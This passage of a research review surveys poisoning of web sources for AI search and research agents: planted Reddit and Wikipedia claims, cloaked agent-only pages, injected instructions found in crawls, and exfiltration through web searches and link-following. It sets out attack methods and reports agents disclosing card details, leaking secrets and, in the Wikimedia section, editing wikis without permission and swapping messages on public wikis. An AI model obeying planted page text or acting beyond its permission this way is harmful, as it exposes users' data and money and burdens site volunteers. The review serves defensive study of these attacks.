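In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless state that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and that the diversity measure misses much of what is distinctive about personal accounts. Both objections are reasonable, since grading coverage and depth doesn't measure whether a recommended restaurant is any good. But they show only that the harm could be larger than measured, and the study has no other evidence that it is. On these figures, blocking looks like a defence that lowers report quality only a little for many purposes.

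An average over all topics can hide a real loss on some of them. For example, someone trying to cancel Comcast may well learn more from former customers than from Comcast. Blocking user-generated pages would probably do much less harm on the topic of weight loss. It could affect OmniThink more severely than Co-STORM, because OmniThink retrieves fewer pages and a larger share of them are user-generated.

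A fixed list of sites also misses some sites where members of the public can post. For example, STORM's clean report on cancelling Xfinity cites Xfinity's own customer forum, which isn't on the list.

Reordering search results is a milder option than blocking. Luo and Chen put pages from publishers first, shops next and user-generated pages last. In their experiment, this lowered the share of answers containing the invented brand from 50.4% to 42.1% without removing any page.

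### Filters, comparisons and screening

Perplexity filters discard text that a language model scores as unusual, on the assumption that poisoned text will be unusual. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. The planted text was less unusual, so these filters would remove genuine Reddit comments first.

Reversing the filter so that it flags smoother text wouldn't help much. Given one poisoned and one genuine snippet, the three detection methods would pick the poisoned one as smoother in 62 to 68% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter would also discard many comments from people who write well. The attacker could probably evade it by writing the sentence by hand, since the smoothness came from GPT-4o-mini.

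The researchers also looked at whether poisoned reports stand out from clean ones, measuring how similar in meaning each poisoned report was to the clean report on the same question. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857, compared with 0.723 between clean reports on different questions from the same topic. The researchers conclude that this kind of output check is ineffective.

The comparison doesn't establish that. Two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions, with or without an attack. A proper baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. Measuring the similarity of whole documents is also a poor way to find one added sentence. Simply comparing the product names in the two reports would have revealed every invented one, although it would also flag names that differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.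 But a developer doesn't have a report known to be clean, and would have to produce one by running the agent again without the suspect pages.

Another option is to have a language model read each snippet and judge whether somebody planted it. Zhang and colleagues calculated what this would cost:

| Agent | Extra model calls per question, user-generated pages only | Extra model calls per question, all pages |
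|---|---|---|
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Checking only user-generated pages increases model calls by 7 to 11%, and checking everything increases them by 33 to 61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable. The experiments didn't test whether a screening model would recognize the planted sentences, so they aren't evidence against this defence. However, a planted restaurant tip can read exactly like a sincere one, and a strict screener would reject both.

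### Whether newer models resist

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. The researchers couldn't run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, because these products search from their companies' own servers, where an outsider can't intercept the results. Testing them would have required publishing the planted text, which the researchers considered unethical. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of search and research agents, drawn from a literature search through September 2026, and found none that had tested poisoning on a commercial product from end to end.

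Several benchmarks from 2026 use newer models, though none repeats WARP's design. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 13 models with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced one or more real search results with their own and counted how often the agent recommended the attacker's product. The attacks' overall success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

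One of their tests put the claim only in the snippet and left the page's text neutral. The attack succeeded in 1.2% of cases on average, far below WARP's rates. The models are newer, but the test also favoured the defender, because the agents usually received the page's text as well, which said nothing about the product, and a passing mention didn't count as success. Attacks succeeded much more often when several sources agreed. With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded in 39% of cases, two different sources in 55% and three in 77%, while repeating the same source made no difference.

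*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. The agents could repeatedly search a fixed collection of about 72,000 real pages and 770 poisoned ones, and choose which pages to open. The main measure, like WARP's conditional mention rate, counts only runs in which the agent saw poisoned text. In the simplest version, the poisoned pages resembled personal or community posts that praised an invented brand without evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the brand in 29.7% of exposed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3%. When the pages also included invented ratings, certificates and test reports, the rates rose to 51.6% and 46.8%.

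These figures are close to WARP's 38 to 51%, under a stricter measure that required the answer to present the brand favourably. But whole pages of praise are a stronger attack than one sentence under a genuine discussion. Luo and Chen compared three styles of attack and found that inserting a paragraph into an otherwise unchanged page, the style closest to WARP, was the weakest on average. The real brands elsewhere on the page seemed to steer the model away from the promoted one.

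A model's ranking in one of these benchmarks poorly predicts its ranking in another. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model and Gemini 3 Flash the least. In Luo and Chen's main experiment, Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of 12 models. The invented brand appeared in 13.3% of its answers, compared with 49.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Luo and Chen used mostly Chinese shopping questions and gave the models ten fixed pages without letting them search further. Which model is safer seems to depend on the questions, the form of the attack and the program around the model.

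Telling models to be careful has had mixed results. In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, a cautionary instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rate of unsupported praise from 29.7% to 17.2%, while its token use rose by half. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed at 33.3%. Luo and Chen's version of the instruction raised the average rate by 10.5 percentage points. They think the warning made models pay attention to an unfamiliar name that they would otherwise have ignored.

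Plain promotion may also not be the best attack on newer agents. Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 research tasks in an offline copy of the web and found that promotional text almost never made the attacker's product the agent's top choice. Text that introduced an invented criterion for comparing products worked better. The agents adopted the criterion, and the attacker's product was their top choice in 16 to 28% of reports.

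## Live demonstrations and manipulation observed on the open web

A few people have planted text on real pages to test whether it lasts on a live site and whether a commercial chatbot picks it up there, which can't be tested with an emulated edit. Others have searched the web for text that strangers planted. They can usually tell what the text was for, but not whether any agent acted on it.

### An invented world champion

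Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security on his own website, took about twenty minutes to plant a false claim online that he was world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a card game from 1994. He knew of no world championship for the game, so he invented one. He registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and published an LLM-written press release there about his victory in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph on the championship to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the press release as its only source.

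Stoner asked a few LLMs who the 6 Nimmt! world champion was, and reports that more than one named him. By his account, the Wikipedia edit had stood since early 2025 when he described the hoax in 2026, and somebody removed it within minutes of his post. About 90% of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues studied came within a day, so this edit lasted much longer than most edits that get reverted. Its quick removal isn't evidence that Wikipedia's patrollers would have found it on their own, because Stoner's post had just disclosed it.

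One case is enough evidence that the attack can work on the live web from beginning to end, but it can't show how often the attack works. Stoner is the only witness, and he doesn't name the chatbots in his text or say how many times he asked or how many answers left him out.

He also deliberately chose a topic that suited him. He estimated that only about ten useful pages on the web deal with the question, and none of them contradicted him. Asking who the champion is also assumes that there is one. A false claim about the world chess champion would have competed with thousands of pages that name the real one.

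We also cannot tell how much the Wikipedia edit contributed. The domain name matches the question almost word for word, so a chatbot might have found the press release without Wikipedia. However, Liu and colleagues' self-hosted blog had no citations after a week. A second invented championship, with a website but no Wikipedia edit, would have been a useful comparison.

Stoner also argues that the false title will enter every leading model trained on Wikipedia after his edit, and will stay there even though the paragraph has been removed. He didn't test this. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, and Stoner added only one paragraph. Anyone could check his claim by asking a newer model the same question with web search switched off.

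### One source that looks like two

The hoax used a *circular citation*. The Wikipedia article cites the press release, which contains the same claims, so a reader who checks the reference finds that the two agree. But the same person wrote both, so the press release provides no independent support for the article.

Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose two websites each get one in ten claims wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same claim about one time in a hundred, but if one copies the other, both will be wrong one time in ten, the same as for a single website.

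An LLM that reads both pages in one search has little evidence of which of these situations it is in. The press release doesn't mention Wikipedia, and the two pages have different addresses and styles. When Chen and colleagues planted several different sources instead of one, they found that agents respond to apparent agreement. An attacker therefore gains by making one claim appear to have several sources, and can add a second website for another $12.

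Stoner suggests looking for recent additions to Wikipedia that rest on a single outside source whose domain was registered at about the same time. This check is easy to automate because registration dates are normally public, and it would have caught his own edit. It would miss an attacker who buys an expired domain with ten years of history, and it would flag honest edits about new organizations with new websites. It still seems useful as a reason for an editor to look more closely.

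He also advises treating similar wording in two sources as a sign that one derives from the other. That rule was reasonable when copying was the easy way to produce a second text. An LLM can now rewrite a press release in ten different styles, so different wording is no longer much evidence that two sources are independent.

### From a Reddit post to a malicious website

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also published their bait on the live web, but they tried to make the agent act rather than just repeat a claim. Their main target was Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They had also attacked MultiOn, a browser agent, but its makers took it offline before the researchers began counting successes.

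The researchers invented a luxury refrigerator and built a website for it with specifications, a privacy notice and a form asking for credit card details. They had Google index the site and wrote several Reddit posts about the refrigerator. Because nobody else had heard of the product, an agent could find the posts by searching, and the researchers didn't have to flood popular forums or mislead real shoppers. They didn't save anything entered in the form.

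A simple post worked best. It had no pictures and told the agent, without giving a real reason, to follow a link and complete the user's task there. The linked website then asked for card details. The researchers had given Computer Use a card number and an address, and it disclosed them in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave the agent the website's URL directly, the attack failed in all 10 trials.

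Ten trials is a small sample, but the contrast is too large for chance to explain. If the real success rate through Reddit were only 70%, ten successes in a row would occur about 3% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust established platforms and extend that trust to the sites those platforms link to, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. The Reddit post contained an instruction as well as a link, while the agent that received only the address never saw the instruction. The agent that read the post may simply have been obeying it. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have isolated the effect of Reddit's name.

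Two further tests gave the same result. In one, the post led to a deliberately suspicious website offering a program that supposedly provided a private internet connection, and Computer Use downloaded and ran it in 10 of 10 trials. In the other, the website told the agent to email the user's parents from the user's account and ask for money or card details. The agent sent the email in all 10 trials, five for each of two messages. The researchers had put the user's login details in the agent's instructions, which made this attack easier than it would be against an agent with no access to email.

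All these rates are measured from when the agent lands on the post. The researchers tested the full route, including the search, to check that it worked, but report no rate for it. The agent dates from late 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

The attack is split between two sites. The Reddit post is short and contains nothing worse than a link, so a moderator has little reason to remove it, while the dangerous text is on a site that the attacker controls. Li and colleagues recommend that agents keep to a list of approved domains and ask the user before opening a new one or downloading a file. If Reddit is on the list, an agent can still read the post but can't open the linked site without asking. This defence wouldn't stop a claim planted in the post itself, because the agent would read it without opening a second site.

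### Pages that only agents see

An attacker who owns a website can choose which page each visitor sees. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that shows people a harmless page and gives agents a different one. Search-engine spammers have long used a similar technique, called *cloaking*, to show Google's crawler a better page than the one people see.

The server can recognize an agent in several ways. Many agents identify themselves when they request a page, and OpenAI publishes the details needed to recognize its own. Browser automation software often leaves a marker that a script on the page can read. Requests from a data centre are more likely to come from an agent than requests from a home connection. An agent may also fill in a form instantly or never move the mouse.

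Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tested the idea on an internal website with documentation for programmers. The site showed the documentation to human visitors, but it asked agents to first prove their identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. He ran the coding program Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases, though he doesn't give the number of trials.

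The result shows that these agents would hand over a key when a documentation page contained a request for one. They would presumably have done the same if the request had been visible to everyone, so the disguise probably didn't make the attack more persuasive. It helps an attacker because a person who checks the page finds nothing wrong.

Cloaking can also deliver planted claims. SPLX, a security company, set up a website for a fictional product designer called Zerphina Quortane. According to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI crawlers such as those of ChatGPT and Perplexity got a version full of criticism. To choose which version to send, the server only had to check the user-agent header, where a crawler identifies itself.

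Contributors to Reddit or Wikipedia can't cloak the text they post there, but they can link to a cloaked page. That page would show its harmless version to a Wikipedia editor who checks the reference, a user who follows a citation in an agent's report, or a security company's crawler, unless the crawler imitated an agent.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

In April 2026, three groups reported on injected instructions they had found on real websites. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) used about half of the October 2025 snapshot, along with results from two services that scan the internet for servers. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Mayur Sewani described ten examples that his employer, the security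 company Forcepoint, found on live sites.

All three began by searching for typical phrases, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Most of the matches are harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious text fitted the page around it, and people checked what was left. Khodayari and colleagues checked their matches by hand, some of them in groups, and kept 12,075 of the 27,860 found in Common Crawl.

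Only they report how common the instructions are. They found the instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 in a million, across 285 websites. The next table adds data from the other two services, for a total of 15,387 instructions. Instructions with more than one aim appear in several rows.

| Aim | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
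| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| No clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions appear to come from website owners annoyed by AI crawlers, not from thieves. The most common instruction is to return random numbers. Promotion is the category most similar to the restaurant and supplement attacks described earlier, but a single website accounts for 541 of the 1,521 cases, so the total overstates how widespread it is.

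Google reports a similar mixture but gives no counts. It found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarize a page fairly, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI visitors away, including one site that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were attempts to obtain private data or make the agent delete the user's files, but these were crude, and Google thought most were experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

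Sewani's examples sound more alarming. One gives exact steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another directs agents to a donation page. He treats all ten as attacks, though several read more like jokes or protests by the site's owner. One tells the model to refuse to discuss the page and offer a poem about corn instead, and another tells it to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows". He reports no test of whether any agent followed the instructions, and doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint examined to find the ten.

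#### Who put them there

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl cases by origin. Website operators were responsible for 80.6% of them, and another 17.6% appeared in material that outside organizations had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments and other contributions from ordinary users made up the remaining 1.8%, or 220 instructions on 127 pages, which is about one page in ten million.

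The scans are mainly evidence about people who put instructions on their own pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page or the server's reply that a browser never displays, and someone commenting on a forum normally can't change those parts. Only 236 of the 15,387 instructions were visible to a person looking at the page.

These instructions are also hard to compare with bad edits on Wikipedia, because the owners control the pages and no editor is trying to remove the instructions. Using older copies from the Internet Archive, Khodayari and colleagues found that 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy already had an instruction a year earlier, and they call the instructions durable. But they started with pages that still had one in October 2025, so they couldn't count any that had come and gone before then. When they checked again in January 2026, about a third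 of the instructions embedded in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

#### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing them. They used 100 different instructions, each on its original page, and gave every model the page in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the server's full reply, and a structured description of the page as a browser would show it. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs.

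Plain text was the most dangerous form, with a rate of 3.9% across all models and 8% for the small ones. In plain text, an instruction hidden by the page's owner looks like any other sentence. The rate was 1.1% when models read the page's code, which contains clues that the instruction was hidden. This lower rate overstates the improvement, because page code is long, and in about a fifth of those runs the model failed before producing a usable answer.

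The closed commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in a quarter of the 800. In a total of six cases across all 13 models, the model warned about the instruction and then followed it.

These rates are low, but the instructions were mostly crude, and the models had no tools. An agent that can send email has more ways to go wrong than a model that only writes a summary. The experiment also included each distinct wording only once, however many sites used it, so its average doesn't represent what an agent would encounter while browsing.

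#### The reported rise, and signs of coordination

Google repeated its search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret without the counts, because a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. The snapshots also differ in size. One with three billion pages is 50% larger than one with two billion, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for this.

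According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which summarizes the Google and Forcepoint reports, neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google's report likewise describes little sophistication and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Sewani, however, saw the same wording on several sites and takes it as a sign of "organized tooling".

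In the larger study, Khodayari and colleagues also found repeated wording, with 54 templates covering 95% of all cases and the one used to request random numbers appearing on 373 websites. The repetition may be uncoordinated, because a phrase that circulates as a joke or as a tip for keeping AI crawlers away would spread in the same way.

#### What the scans could not see

Google's search of Common Crawl left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google plans to study those sites separately. The search probably missed recent Reddit threads, because Reddit changed its rules in July 2024 to block nearly all crawlers except those of Google's search engine. This is a serious omission because research agents often retrieve Reddit threads.

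Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary crawler would also miss instructions that a site shows only to agents. They mention a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on instructions that websites disguise or assemble only when the page loads. A search for fixed phrases can miss those, and it also misses instructions in languages other than English.

More importantly for public sources, none of these searches could have found a planted claim, because they looked for instructions to a machine. Stoner's paragraph about a card game contains no such instructions, and neither does a comment recommending a restaurant. Reddit could contain thousands of paid recommendations even if a scan found no injected instructions there.

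### Suspected promotion on r/Biohackers

Volunteer moderators are the best-placed witnesses to planted claims on Reddit. r/Biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators stopped allowing new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved medicines, while others discussed on the forum have been tested only in animals.

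404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes the moderators' two reasons: interest in peptides had exploded, and companies were using the forum for "AEO", or AI-engine optimization, which means publishing material so that chatbots will mention a product. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), members can still discuss peptides in weekly collective threads, which leave the moderators fewer places to watch.

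One moderator described how they think the campaigns work. An account asks a broad question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Hundreds of sincere replies make the thread popular, which makes chatbots more likely to use it. Other accounts then mention a brand where it fits. These accounts have often posted about unrelated things for a while to look like ordinary members, and some belong to real people whom the company pays.

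404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a case shared by a moderator, in which someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After other members had replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking for it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread. If the moderator was right, the app's makers held back the link so that the thread could become popular, and moderators could read it, before it contained anything to object to.

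Moderators have little evidence in such cases, because they can see accounts, timing and wording, but not who pays for a post. One moderator told 404 Media that detection had largely become "pattern recognition", and worried about punishing sincere members. Moderators also can't easily tell a company that wants to influence ChatGPT from one that wants to reach the forum's 830,000 members, because the same comment serves both purposes.

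Some companies advertise services meant to influence chatbots. PPC Land quotes RedRover, which offers "an army of agents" that publish blog articles and Reddit posts to improve a client's standing in both ordinary search and AI answers. Liu and colleagues bought a similar service for $14. Advertisements don't prove that these services work, but they do show that moderators who suspect such campaigns are right that a market for them exists.

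None of the reports shows a chatbot repeating one of the suspected posts. The closest case is the emulated supplement attack by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the planted text themselves. To link a real campaign to chatbots' answers, someone would have to ask chatbots the same questions before and after the suspicious comments appeared, and again after moderators removed the comments.

Reddit says it combines automated detection with human review and will ask suspicious accounts that appear automated to verify that a person is behind them. It also told 404 Media that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users notice them. That risk may deter a brand that cares about its reputation, but it matters less to a seller of unapproved compounds who can come back under another name. The new rules on r/Biohackers apply only to new posts, so any agent that searches for the older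 threads can still find them.

### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

In 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that AI agents had edited its wikis without permission, and that it believed OpenAI operated them. The Foundation began investigating after several organizations disclosed that agents had tried to break into websites and that OpenAI's agents had used other public wikis to exchange messages.

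Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", practice areas where anyone can try out the editing tools, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few edits changed the settings of a tool that helps editors format citations. The Wikimedia Foundation thinks these edits may have been malicious and that the agents wanted the tool to fetch data from other websites for them. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking service in the same way.

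This was not poisoning. Nobody planted a claim or an instruction for readers' agents to find, and an agent looking up a fact on Wikipedia has no reason to visit a sandbox. The Wikimedia Foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. The more tangible harm came from the agents' millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial failure of one of the foundation's data services in May.

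Wikipedia allows automated editing only when the operator discloses it and the community approves, and nobody had asked for approval in these cases. The Wikimedia Foundation says the edits were difficult to find and trace to their source, even though the agents seem to have made little effort to deceive human readers. It worries that agents could make many misleading edits, which volunteers would have to find and undo.

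It wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can decide how to deal with them. This conflicts with one defence against agent-only pages. Zychlinski advises developers to vary the details that servers use to recognize an agent, so that it receives the same page as a human visitor. This makes the agent harder to deceive by cloaking, but if it edits Wikipedia, the volunteers will have more trouble recognizing it as a machine.

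## Experiments on agents that pass text on or act on it

Most of the attacks described so far put a false statement in an answer, which a person can read and doubt. A poisoned page can do more damage when an agent passes its output to another program or acts on it directly.

### One altered article in three positions

Suppose Wikipedia has an article about a model of office air purifier, and a stranger adds a sentence claiming that only a shop called Brightleaf still sells the replacement filters. (The purifier and the shop are hypothetical.)

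At one company, an employee asks a chatbot where to buy filters. The chatbot names Brightleaf and cites the article. The employee may order from the shop, but may also compare prices first or remember that the last filters came from somewhere else.

A second company uses a summariser, a model that reads public pages about the office equipment and fills in a form for the purchasing system. The summariser enters Brightleaf as the supplier. The purchasing system receives only this entry, which looks the same as one an employee typed. The form stays wrong even if a Wikipedia editor deletes the sentence the next morning.

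A third company gives an agent a payment card and tells it to reorder filters when they run low. The agent reads the article and pays Brightleaf, and deleting the sentence afterward doesn't reverse the payment.

Position matters even more for an injected instruction. Suppose the added sentence tells AI systems to send the company's order history to an outside address. A chatbot without tools can't send anything. The summariser can't either, but it may copy the instruction into the form, where a second model with more permissions may follow it. The paying agent may be able to follow it directly.

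### Malicious messages that spread between agents

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, presented at the AAAI conference, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied hand-offs between seven agents with different jobs in a simulated chemistry laboratory. All the agents ran on OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. One managed the project and another could run the laboratory robot. After the agents had started their normal work, the researchers sent one of the other five a malicious message meant to cause a chemical reaction that would wreck the laboratory. The message normally had to pass through at least one hand-off to reach the robot.

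Without a defence, 23% of the simulations ended in an explosion. The agents rarely copied the message word for word. In one published run, the first agent presented the demand as an urgent change of project, the next reported the change to the manager, and the manager told the robot's operator to get ready. The operator therefore received the order from its own boss, and a filter that looked for the original wording would have missed it.

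The researchers tested two kinds of defence: a general safety instruction in each agent's system prompt, and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. Each had a passive version, which focused on refusing, and an active version, in which the agent also warned the other agents. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents followed.

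| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

In these averages, only the instructions show the trade-off between security and cooperation that the paper's summary describes. The loss of cooperation was extreme for one version of GPT-4o, which followed 92% of the harmless requests without a defence and 17% with the active instruction. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. Each row covers 180 simulations, so the active vaccine's lead over the active instruction is only four simulations and could easily be chance. Its lead over no defence is 24 simulations, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

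Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd requests is a crude measure of cooperation. They also sent the malicious message straight to an agent, so their results show what happens after an attack reaches an agent, but not how often an attack through a web page would do so.

#### Hand-offs through memory and files

An agent can also pass text to its own later sessions by storing it in memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. In the MINJA experiment, which the survey covers, attackers who could only send queries to the agent got their records into its memory 98.2% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often the stored records caused harm, and the attackers were users of the agent, not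 publishers of web pages. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers research up to April 2026, tests attacks that work across sessions.

Ordinary files can carry an instruction in the same way. In *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an attack that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot alter the document it is drafting and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later uses the new document as a source spreads the instructions further, even if the original source no longer exists. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published, but no mitigation yet covers the whole class of attack.

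The developers of Cline, a coding agent, had an agent sort the problem reports that anyone could post on GitHub. Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make this agent install a program of the attacker's choice. The agent could not access the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that could, and a poisoned file left there could steal the keys. The developers were slow to act on Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorized version of Cline that installed an extra program but did nothing worse. A poisoned public page thus led to a supply-chain attack in the ordinary sense, because the victims were people who installed Cline.

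### Leaking internal files through a web search

An agent that can search the web and read a company's files can leak those files. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), Rall, Bauer and colleagues at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg built such an agent and put a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha" in its internal files. They then asked the agent to summarize a web page containing part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence.

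The page also contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to look up the secret, write it into a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. The server would record the address, and with it the secret, in its log, so the attacker doesn't need the agent to have email or any other tool for sending messages. As Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* points out, a filter that screens what users type doesn't help, because the user has typed nothing harmful.

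The researchers hosted the page themselves and sent the agent straight to it, so the study doesn't measure how long such an edit would last on Wikipedia or how often a search would return it. They wrote 89 versions of the instruction, put each into 12 forms, and tested each of the resulting 1,068 texts once on every model. The agents had no safeguards beyond the models' own training.

Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, and the next most vulnerable model, Mercury, in 29.1%. Fifteen of the 28 models had rates below 2%. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it. A model's size did not reliably predict its leak rate. Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, leaked the secret in 10.1% of attempts, while an OpenAI model with 21 billion did so in 1.0%. Plain instructions worked better than disguised ones, and some of the most successful wordings had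 been public since 2023.

Rall and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the model can reliably steal data if there are no adequate defences. The average success rates do understate the danger, since an attacker would try many versions of the attack in private and publish the best one. But six models resisted every version, which is hard to reconcile with "reliably".

#### Leaks that the answer doesn't reveal

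Reading the agent's answer is a poor way to detect such a theft. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions in a page's title and description, which many assistants fetch automatically to preview a link. Their agent sent out secret data in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the final answer missed 95% of these leaks. The agent ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters, and the secret was already in its input, so the 89% rate is weak evidence about stronger systems. Checks on the answer will probably miss leaks in other systems too, because an agent can write a good summary after making a harmful request.

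Lan and colleagues found that warnings in the prompt gave limited protection. Restricting the domains the agent could contact and checking where links redirect worked considerably better.

Such restrictions have to be exact. Anthropic's Claude has a tool for opening web pages that accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This stopped the model from writing private data into a new address. But Ayush Paul, whose work Willison describes, built a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude followed one link after another to spell out the user's name, home city and employer for the website's owner. Choosing one of 26 links reveals up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information, so an agent can leak data through the links it chooses. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow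 links from pages it has opened.

### How often current agents obey a page

In 2024, the AgentDojo benchmark set the pattern for testing agents that use tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Its standard attacks are now a weak test of some of the best models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a version with several cooperating agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, while GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1% of them. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to better attacks than those in the benchmark.

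*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants, free to invent new attacks, made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and the attack met criteria for concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with some successes against every model. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models transferred to other models at rates of 44 to 81%.

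Developers' own claims are more optimistic. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", pointing to its system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests and risks. His statement compares the model with Anthropic's earlier ones and gives no failure rate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, 720 attacks failed against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 5 and two other recent models. Claude Code was in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier approves or blocks each action.

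Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to attack his assistant by email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and held a secret, and its rules explicitly barred it from revealing secrets or running commands in response to an email. Nobody succeeded, which surprised Willison, who describes both tests.

| Test | Agent's work | Attempts | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Using tools, coding, operating a computer | Over 271,000 on 13 models | Attackers saw the whole conversation | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
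| Trajectory Labs | Coding | 720, from 72 scenarios | Classifier checked actions | 0% |
| Irarrázaval's challenge | Handling email | 6,000 | Rules in the prompt | 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Simulated accounts | 949 per model | No added defence | 0–36.1% |

The competition's percentages are shares of all attempts, including failed drafts that the author of a poisoned page would never publish, so more than 0.5% of serious attacks may succeed against a model with a rate of 0.5%. But attackers on the open web usually see less than the participants did, which makes drafting harder.

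None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if they were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% range). The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, however, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%. At 0.4%, a page that agents read 10,000 times would cause about 40 harmful actions.

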